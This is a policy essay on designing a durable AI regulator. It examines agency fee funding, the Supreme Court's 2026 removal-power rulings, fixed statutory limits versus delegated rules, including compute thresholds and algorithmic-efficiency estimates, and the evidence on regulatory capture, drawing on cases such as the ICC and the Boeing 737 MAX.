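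These studies can't prove that haste caused the harm, since the hardest cases may take longest and finish near the deadline. Philipson and colleagues estimate that faster reviews also saved lives. The evidence does suggest that the promises attached to the fees matter at least as much as who pays them. For years the FDA could spend its drug fees only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs already in use. An AI law could tie fees to completed inspections or follow-up tests as well as to speed.

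### Fee recovery at the nuclear regulator

Since the early 1990s Congress has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The commission bills applicants by the hour for reviewing their plans and charges every operating reactor an annual fee. Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend, so the fees save taxpayers money but don't give the commission control of its budget. The commission lost about 500 staff despite the fees.

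Hourly billing gives applicants a reason to complain about every extra question. Under the ADVANCE Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors from $318 to $148 in October 2025, and public money has to cover the difference. Annual fees are a problem when few companies pay them. As reactors closed, the owners of the remaining ones faced larger shares of the commission's fixed costs, and in 2019 Congress capped the annual fee.

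The savings-bank regulator that let Washington Mutual make reckless mortgages before 2008 received more than a tenth of its fees from that bank. An AI regulator would probably have even fewer companies to charge. If five frontier developers shared its costs equally and one stopped paying, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income or have to raise the others' bills by a quarter. Charging a wider range of companies, such as large data-centre operators and businesses that deploy AI, would reduce its dependence on each developer, as would setting the charge by a formula in law that the companies can't renegotiate.

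### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

The CFPB shows why independent funding can't be considered separately from protection from dismissal, since a president who controls the head of an agency also influences how the agency uses its money. Congress thought for ninety years that it could limit that control.

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his economic programme. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of these. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) a unanimous Supreme Court ruled for Humphrey's estate. The Court had said in 1926 that presidents may dismiss executive officers at will, but it reasoned that the FTC's work mainly resembled that of a legislature or a court.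 Congress later created many more commissions with similar protection.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, began from the clause that vests "the executive Power" in one president. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that voters can hold the president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can dismiss them. He relied heavily on debates in the first Congress, in 1789, which he read as settling the question. He added that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the government's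 name, all powers the Court had already called executive. In his view, protection from dismissal had never made commissioners independent of politics, because they often became more dependent on Congress instead.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officers, and that the founders disagreed about it. She argued that accountability to the president is valuable, but so are stable government and impartial decisions, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had balanced these goals by creating independent commissions. She also explained that Congress usually reserves some seats on a commission for the opposition party, but that without removal protection, a president can now fire those members and leave the seats empty. The FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled.

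Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave these agencies great power on the understanding that presidents would not fully control it. Because a president can veto any bill to take that power back, Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to withdraw what it granted by simple majority. One of Gorsuch's examples was the Federal Communications Commission chairman's threat over Jimmy Kimmel's jokes.

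Gorsuch's point matters a great deal for early entrenchment. Presidents would want to keep a strong AI licensing power, so it would be hard to repeal, but each new president could decide how strictly to use it and against whom. The ruling doesn't abolish any agency. In earlier cases, the Court struck out only the dismissal clause and left the agency's other powers in force, a practice Roberts points to in a footnote.

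### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's board. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices held that the president had to tell her the evidence and let her respond before firing her. They also held that the law protecting the Fed's governors is constitutional. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

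Roberts relied on the history of national banks. In 1791, the first Congress chartered a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, because the founders feared that politicians would manipulate the currency. Congress chartered a second such bank in 1816, and the Court saw the Fed as the successor to both. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far to the rule that presidents may dismiss senior executive officers at will. The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook, if true, would justify dismissing her.

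Sotomayor, who joined the ruling for Cook, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the founders' reasoning should apply only to money. Her question is fair, but it won't help an AI regulator while the majority looks for precedents from the 1790s, because no founding-era body resembles such a regulator.

### A protected chair in Britain

Legal protection from dismissal can fail even where it is valid, because ministers can press an official to resign. British law limits the grounds on which ministers may dismiss the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and polices monopolies. In January 2025, three weeks after the CMA gained new powers over the largest technology companies, its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down under pressure from ministers who wanted it to do more for economic growth. They appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business,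 as interim chair.

Bokkerink agreed to leave, so ministers never had to prove a ground for dismissal. Legal protection therefore helped less than an American might expect. The authority kept using its new powers, and in October 2025 it brought Google and Apple under the regime for large technology companies. Losing the chair did less damage than the CFPB suffered, probably in part because the rest of the board and the senior staff stayed.

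### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes several options that Congress still has. Congress can put a commission in charge, with seats for both parties and fixed terms, though the president can cut any term short. It could also require a quorum or a supermajority before the commission acts. A president who fired the opposition's members would then leave the agency unable to decide anything until the Senate confirmed replacements. Such voting rules protect strict regulation much better under licensing than under ordinary standards, because companies that need the commission's vote to release a model have a strong reason to press the president to fill the seats.

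Independent funding through fees also remains lawful. The 2024 ruling on the CFPB still stands, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long been funded by the fees it charges banks. Congress could let an AI regulator collect and spend its fees without an annual vote, and could set the amount in the statute so that a hostile head can't ask for zero. Because money alone would not have made the CFPB open more cases, Congress could also require the regulator to carry out a minimum number of inspections and let outsiders sue if it doesn't.

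Civil-service rules, which protect ordinary government employees from dismissal without cause, are a less certain defence. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) notes that the ruling for Trump doesn't directly address them but opens the way for challenges. Gorsuch pointed out that the administration also issued a rule in 2026 moving tens of thousands of policy posts outside the normal protections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger, who found some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and thought it could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. And the CFPB lost its 679 people without laying any of them off. AI specialists could find better-paid work more easily than most officials, so an AI regulator might lose staff even faster.

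Congress could also create a body within the legislative branch to test AI models and report on them. The Supreme Court left room for officials whose work is "of an investigative and informative nature" and helps Congress to legislate. The president can't dismiss the head of GAO, for example, who serves a 15-year term. But the Court treats enforcing a law against private parties as executive power, so such a body could not issue licences or stop a release, and might have trouble forcing companies to grant it access. It would also need money every year from Congress, which stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

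The ruling does not apply to state agencies, because it concerns only the federal president's powers. In California, the governor, the attorney general and leaders of both legislative houses share appointments to the privacy regulator's five-member board, so no single politician can replace everyone on it. The ballot measure that created the regulator guaranteed it at least $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. How well New York's AI office is protected will depend on that state's rules about funding and dismissal.

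States can also help when a federal regulator stops enforcing the law. The 2010 act lets state attorneys general enforce many of its consumer protections. OPB's *Judge orders Trump administration to continue to seek funding for the CFPB* (2025) reports that 21 states and the District of Columbia sued to keep the bureau funded. A federal AI law could give states the same enforcement power. Enforcement would then depend less on one president's appointees, although companies might face different interpretations in different states.

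## Fixed rules in statute or rules an agency can update

Congress can put exact limits in the statute, or it can state an aim and let the agency write the rules. A new agency head can't change a limit that Congress has enacted, which matters more now that presidents can dismiss commissioners at will. But a fixed limit can come to mean something quite different as technology changes.

### The Delaney Clause

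In 1958 Congress required companies to show that new food additives were safe. A clause named after Representative James Delaney added that no additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Chemists at the time could usually detect residues only in parts per million. As their instruments improved to parts per billion and beyond, the clause became much stricter without any amendment, because it now applied to traces that nobody would have noticed in 1958.

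Federal agencies tried to exempt trivial risks from the clause, but courts stopped them. The FDA wanted to permit two dyes used in cosmetics, one of which carried an estimated lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risk was trivial but found no exception for trivial risks in the version of the clause that covers dyes. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another court stopped the EPA from making a similar exception for pesticide residues in processed food. The strict rule could increase danger, because it kept new pesticides off the market while older, riskier ones stayed in use.

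Congress could still make exceptions. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. After a public outcry, Congress suspended the ban within months and kept renewing the suspension. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in people. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticides from the clause, and the House vote was 417 to 0. The new test, "reasonable certainty" of no harm, also covered raw food and usually required an extra margin of safety for children, so the law became stricter in some ways.

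The rest of the clause remains in force. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of the food dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats, although the agency did not think people faced the same danger. The Delaney Clause blocked reinterpretation for decades, but its rigidity gave Congress good reasons to reopen the law. An AI rule that forbade any model with a "detectable" dangerous ability would probably run into the same problem as tests improved.

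### Car emissions and the right to sue

The Clean Air Act of 1970 also contained numbers, but they measured the pollution itself. Congress required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. No car maker yet knew how to make these cuts at a reasonable cost. The EPA could postpone each deadline by one year.

In 1973 the agency granted a postponement after a court ordered it to reconsider its first refusal. It also set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 cars needed catalytic converters, which clean exhaust. Congress then delayed the full limits again. In 1977 manufacturers warned that they could not legally sell the next year's models, and Congress moved the deadlines to 1980 and 1981. It also relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, and did not restore the stricter limit until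 the 1990 amendments.

One of the country's largest industries therefore won years of delay, but it still had to install the technology. The fixed numbers helped because everyone could see how far a car was from meeting them, and legislators who wanted to weaken the rule had to vote for a higher number or a later date. A limit in grams per mile also meant the same thing as engines improved, whereas better laboratory instruments changed what the Delaney Clause prohibited.

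Congress also used delegation in the same act, requiring the EPA to set limits for common pollutants in outdoor air and letting citizens sue if the agency failed to perform a mandatory duty. The EPA acknowledged that lead was harmful but preferred to reduce it in petrol rather than set an air limit. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Train* (1976), a federal appeals court ruled that the act required a limit, and the EPA set one in 1978.

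### The Federal Trade Commission's setback in 1980

The Federal Trade Commission had much broader discretion. Since 1938 it had been able to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in almost any trade, and in 1975 Congress confirmed that it could write binding rules against them. In 1978, under chairman Michael Pertschuk, the commission proposed to ban television advertising aimed at children too young to understand it, and advertising for the most sugary foods aimed at somewhat older children.

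Broadcasters, advertisers and makers of toys, cereal and sweets fought the proposal. The Washington Post also opposed it, accusing the commission of becoming a "national nanny". Other trades, including funeral directors and used-car dealers, were fighting separate rules at the same time. Congress let the commission's funding lapse in the spring of 1980, which briefly closed it. The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act then barred the commission from restricting children's advertising as unfair, and suspended its power to base any advertising rule on unfairness. The wider suspension ended in 1994, when Congress wrote a definition of unfairness into the statute, but the bar on the children's advertising rule remains.

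The 1980 act also allowed the two houses of Congress together to veto new rules, until the Supreme Court held such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Courts still enforce the act's procedural requirements. In *Custom Communications v. FTC* (2025), a federal appeals court struck down a rule meant to make subscriptions easier to cancel because the FTC had skipped a preliminary study of costs and benefits that the act required.

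A vague mandate let the commission address a problem that Congress had not foreseen, but it left the commission with little defence when opponents said it had gone too far, because it could not point to a vote in Congress for limits on children's advertising. The commission had also angered many industries at once, so the episode doesn't prove that any broad delegation will fail. But an AI regulator with power over every "unfair" use of AI would face a similarly wide coalition of opponents, since its rules might apply to almost every business.

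### What judges now require of a delegation

Two Supreme Court doctrines make vague delegations riskier than they were in 1978. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they preferred another. The Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge to a rule that made some herring boats pay for the federal observers they carried, although the statute did not clearly allow the government to charge that fleet. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute for themselves.

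This can protect strict regulation as well as limit it. An agency head hostile to regulation can no longer expect judges to defer to a new, weaker reading of an old law. But if an AI statute regulated "advanced models" without defining them, a judge would decide what the phrase meant, and the agency might be unable to change that meaning later.

Under the major questions doctrine, as the Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA*, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Court was suspicious partly because the EPA had found so large a power in a seldom-used provision. Judges assess significance when the agency acts, not when Congress passes the law, so a vague grant of authority over AI might support a rule while the industry is small but not once the economy depends on it. That is a serious problem for Callander's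 proposal to delegate early, because the grant would weaken just when it was supposed to become useful.

Clear drafting can solve much of the problem, as tobacco law shows. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996 under its general power over drugs and medical devices, and lost in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). In 2009 Congress gave the agency explicit authority over cigarettes and let it extend the law to other tobacco products by rule, which it did for e-cigarettes in 2016. A federal appeals court upheld this delegation in *Big Time Vapes v. FDA* (2020), noting that Congress had set the purpose, defined a tobacco product and made many of the main policy choices itself.

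Congress could write an AI statute in the same way. It could state that the agency may block or suspend the release of a model, so that nobody has to infer this power from a general duty to promote safety. It could also direct the agency to define "frontier model" by rule, starting from a definition in the statute and using listed factors to change it. *Loper Bright* allows this, because the Court accepted that Congress may authorize an agency to define a term. Courts then check whether the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. The Constitution still requires Congress to supply some guiding principle, and several justices want to enforce that requirement more strictly.

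### Compute thresholds and the power to move them

AI laws already contain numbers that technical progress can make obsolete. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change its threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category, and a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong there.

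Only the California Legislature can change the state's threshold. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature's summary. SB 53 at first gave a similar power to the attorney general. According to a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis, legislators removed that power "to address opposition concerns" and substituted an annual report from the Department of Technology. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The concession may have helped the bill pass, but supporters now need a new vote whenever the threshold needs to change.

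Developers find ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually covers less of what it was meant to cover. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first compared different sizes of Meta's Llama models, built with the same methods, to find how much capability rises with computing alone. They call this slope *k*. They then attributed the remaining yearly improvement of leading models, Δ*b*, to better algorithms. The computing needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

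exp(Δ*b* / *k*) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. It would drop below the European threshold after about 15 months. The next table also uses two other estimates of the gains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of threefold, and Ho and colleagues get twentyfold when they estimate *k* only from Llama 3.1.

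| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Ho and colleagues report an even wider full range, from no gain to fiftyfold. They also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, the lowest numbers in the table are probably too low.

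This problem seems to have already arrived. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Some of these models set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points to a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Because Kaplan's claim covers only most of the models, Anthropic's largest may still exceed 10^26, and a developer that has trained even one such model falls under California's law. But the law requires a published report only for each frontier model, as the National Law Review explains, so a record-setting model below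 10^26 would not need one.

Other critics think the thresholds cover too much. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected in the autumn to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. He put leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher, and warned that the bill would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. More companies will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, but a threshold of 10^27 would have missed most of Anthropic's models this year.

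These complaints assume different purposes, which require moving the threshold in opposite directions. To keep covering a given level of danger, the threshold must fall as algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would fall in about three years to roughly the computing OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and would cover many developers. To cover only the leading companies, the threshold must rise as they train larger models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) defends the second purpose for a national registry of models. Hadfield and two colleagues proposed in 2023 to start the registry just above the largest existing model. They expected the threshold to move because it marked the limit of the government's knowledge rather than the point where danger began. A statute that lets an agency update the threshold should state which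 purpose it serves. Otherwise the agency could raise the threshold and exempt dangerous models while claiming to keep the law up to date.

Compute still has practical advantages. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires reviewers to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Planned compute does fairly well on the first two. Verification is harder because companies seldom publish their totals, and Kaplan's disclosure surprised outsiders who had estimated higher figures.

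### Other triggers

A capability test would apply the law to models that can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, however little computing power was used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. A model can also score higher when given more time to think, so its result depends partly on how much the tester spends. Companies also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under the law. Legislators could reduce that incentive by requiring outside tests of every model from a large developer, but they would then need a separate criterion for which developers are large.

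Engineers have proposed using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. It reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. However, three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic instead proposes combining tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors.

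Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies rather than to individual models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models do, and that some dangers, such as poor protection of a secret algorithm, aren't specific to any one model. Covering companies also avoids hard questions about what counts as training, such as whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data. But while the law would cover the first companies to reach a dangerous capability, it could miss companies that spend less than the threshold and copy that capability later. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and computing becomes 1.3 times cheaper, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in two years.

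Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors. But it can come long after a developer has raised large sums. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in 2024 before it had a product to sell. California requires its fullest safety plans only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that legislators increased from $100 million while narrowing the bill.

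In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The financial condition would spare the small startups Sacks worries about, but it would also spare a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic says that a capability threshold may make sense as the computing needed for dangerous models falls. A law that covered developers meeting either condition, rather than both, would miss fewer dangerous models but burden more harmless ones.

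Lawmakers can schedule reviews to correct whichever trigger they choose, but a deadline doesn't ensure that anyone acts. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its air-quality limits every five years. The agency left the 1978 limit for lead unchanged for thirty years, until a Missouri environmental group sued and a court ordered a review. The new limit was a tenth of the old one. California's department must report every year, but legislators can ignore its advice.

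A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, forces a decision, but it also lets opponents end the law just by blocking renewal. Federal inspectors, for example, used to check security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants to keep terrorists from obtaining dangerous materials. Their authority was due to expire in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the programme lapsed.

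In 1984, when many members of Congress distrusted the Reagan administration's handling of toxic waste, Congress told the EPA to write treatment standards for hazardous waste in stages. If the agency missed the final deadline, companies could not bury untreated waste on land. Industry therefore needed the rules, and the EPA issued the last group on the day they were due in May 1990. An AI law could similarly lower its compute threshold every two years unless the regulator published a replacement with its reasons. Developers would then want the regulator to have enough staff to set a new threshold, though they would also have a strong reason to influence the one it chose.

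## Regulatory capture and the danger of entrenching the wrong regulator

AI developers have a reason to influence any regulator with power over them. Critics of early entrenchment expect the developers to succeed, and argue that a durable regulator serving the largest AI companies would be worse than a weak one. It could keep out their competitors, give the public false confidence that someone had checked the models, and override states that tried to check them properly. The protections that stopped the industry from abolishing the regulator would also stop anyone else from doing so. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to the "subtler and more enduring danger" of regulatory capture.

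Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator does the public one unit of good a year until the industry captures it, and one unit of harm a year afterwards. Under an ordinary statute, the industry captures it after 10 years and Congress abolishes it after 15, for a net benefit of 5 units (10 − 5). If entrenchment keeps the regulator alive for 45 years without delaying capture, the result is a net harm of 25 units (10 − 35). The entrenched regulator does more net good than the ordinary one only if it resists capture for more than 25 years. Supporters of entrenchment therefore have to show that their design delays capture as well as abolition.

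### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle of regulatory commissions. Reformers campaign for a commission, sometimes for decades, until a crisis leads to a statute creating one. The new commission is eager but inexperienced, and the firms it regulates are better organised. As the public loses interest, officials come to rely on the industry for information and political support. Eventually the commission mainly protects the firms, until a scandal revives demand for reform. Bernstein thought that independence from the president made this worse, because it left a commission with no other powerful ally. If that is right, insulating an AI regulator from politicians could make it more dependent on AI companies.

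The economist George Stigler wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry has reason to prefer a licensing rule to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it, while a licensing rule keeps them out. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since 1938, and that the number of federally licensed trucking companies had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously.

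Stigler also compared the states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railroads made longer journeys and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these factors explained about half of the variation in limits. The pattern fits lobbying by farmers and railroads, although better roads can also bear more weight. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate it with the idea.

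In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how an industry can get such rules without defending them in public. Baptists had moral reasons to support laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both while mentioning only the Baptists. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described a similar alliance behind the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, which pushed new power stations to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned cleaner western coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, and eastern mining companies wanted to keep selling their higher-sulphur coal.

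In AI, the Baptists would be people worried about safety and the bootleggers would be large developers that can afford to comply. The investor Marc Andreessen made this comparison in 2023 while arguing against AI regulation, which his firm had a financial interest in preventing. The forum post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes warnings of capture like this as a tactic industries use to avoid regulation. The warning may still be correct, but it needs evidence.

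### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars have diagnosed capture far too easily. Stigler inferred the purpose of a law from who gained by it, but almost any regulation benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
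- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

At least one alleged case of capture has failed this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and scholars blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a study of the records found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Moss and Carpenter accept that the test can miss real cases of capture, because companies seldom write down an intention to harm the public.

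Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if the regulation's benefits still exceed its ordinary costs plus the harm that capture adds, and strong if they don't. A rule that prevents $10 billion of damage and costs $4 billion is still worth having if capture adds $3 billion of harm, but not if it adds $7 billion. They suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think that industries now try to weaken rules, which they call corrosive capture, more often than they try to obtain them. In that case, abolishing the regulator would give the industry what it wanted, so the remedy is to repair or replace the regulator.

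### The Interstate Commerce Commission

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission five years earlier. Olney expected the commission to increasingly share the railroads' views and to shield them from harsher laws, so he thought it wise "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one lawyer expected.

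The commission's record on railroads was mixed. In 1961 Southern Railway tried to use larger wagons to cut its grain rates by about 60%. Competing carriers objected, and the commission held up the cuts for years, protecting those carriers from the railroad's lower rates.

The evidence of capture is much stronger for trucking. In 1935, with the railroads' support, Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission. A new company had to show that the public needed its service, and existing companies could object. Trucking companies also set prices together, and in 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto to exempt them from antitrust law. After courts ruled in the 1950s that poultry was exempt from the commission's control, the cost of trucking it fell by about a third, according to the Agriculture Department. The main trucking association and the Teamsters union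 fought to keep the system, but Congress opened the industry to competition in 1980. The number of licensed carriers rose from about 18,000 to more than 40,000 by 1990.

The trucking rules lasted 45 years, and the commission survived until the end of 1995. No supermajority requirement protected either. The companies that profited from the rules defended them, just as beneficiaries defend Social Security. A captured regulator can therefore become entrenched even if its founders never planned it, which strengthens the critics' case. But Congress eventually removed the trucking rules by ordinary legislation, which might have taken longer if a formal barrier to repeal had existed.

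### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees check designs on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a survey that year of the Boeing employees doing this work, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

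The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

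The FAA's delegation of oversight to Boeing fits corrosive capture fairly well. The aerospace industry had lobbied for more delegation, which Congress encouraged in laws passed in 2012 and 2018. But Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, so the agency's failures don't necessarily show that it was serving the company. Flying had also become far safer during the decades of delegation, so the public was much better off with the FAA than without it. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act for it. An AI regulator that relied on developers to test their own models would also struggle to know what they had left out.

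### Officials who move to industry

Many regulators later work for companies they oversaw. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) found that 15 of 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the Food and Drug Administration went on to work or consult for the drug industry. That figure can't show whether the prospect of a job changed their decisions.

Other studies of this effect have had conflicting results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that other researchers cited the agency's patents less as a result. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers across 284 cases. Their results mostly supported the opposite theory, that officials enforce the law harder to impress future employers. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012)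 found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office, so clients had evidently been paying for access as well as expertise.

The patent and securities results may differ because the next employers value different things. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who knows how to build a tough case. AI evaluators would probably find their best-paid jobs with the few developers whose models they had tested, so their position would be closer to that of the patent examiners.

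### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most in AI policy.

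| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners | 13 |
| Funding and computing power for academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social or technical status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model already cost billions of dollars. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the counts measure what experts considered important rather than what changed a law.

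*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits for 27 patterns of corporate influence. It found 249 cases, most often arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation" and disputed readings or violations of existing law. Few of these cases would pass Carpenter and Moss's test, since a company can openly argue that regulation stifles innovation and may be right.

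Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little sign that companies were using their control of technical information to overwhelm officials with evidence in written comments to agencies. They studied 2,664 comments about 40 possible federal AI rules and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as much research. But the study left out reports attached to comments, where some companies may put their evidence, and companies with private access to officials have less need to cite sources in public comments.

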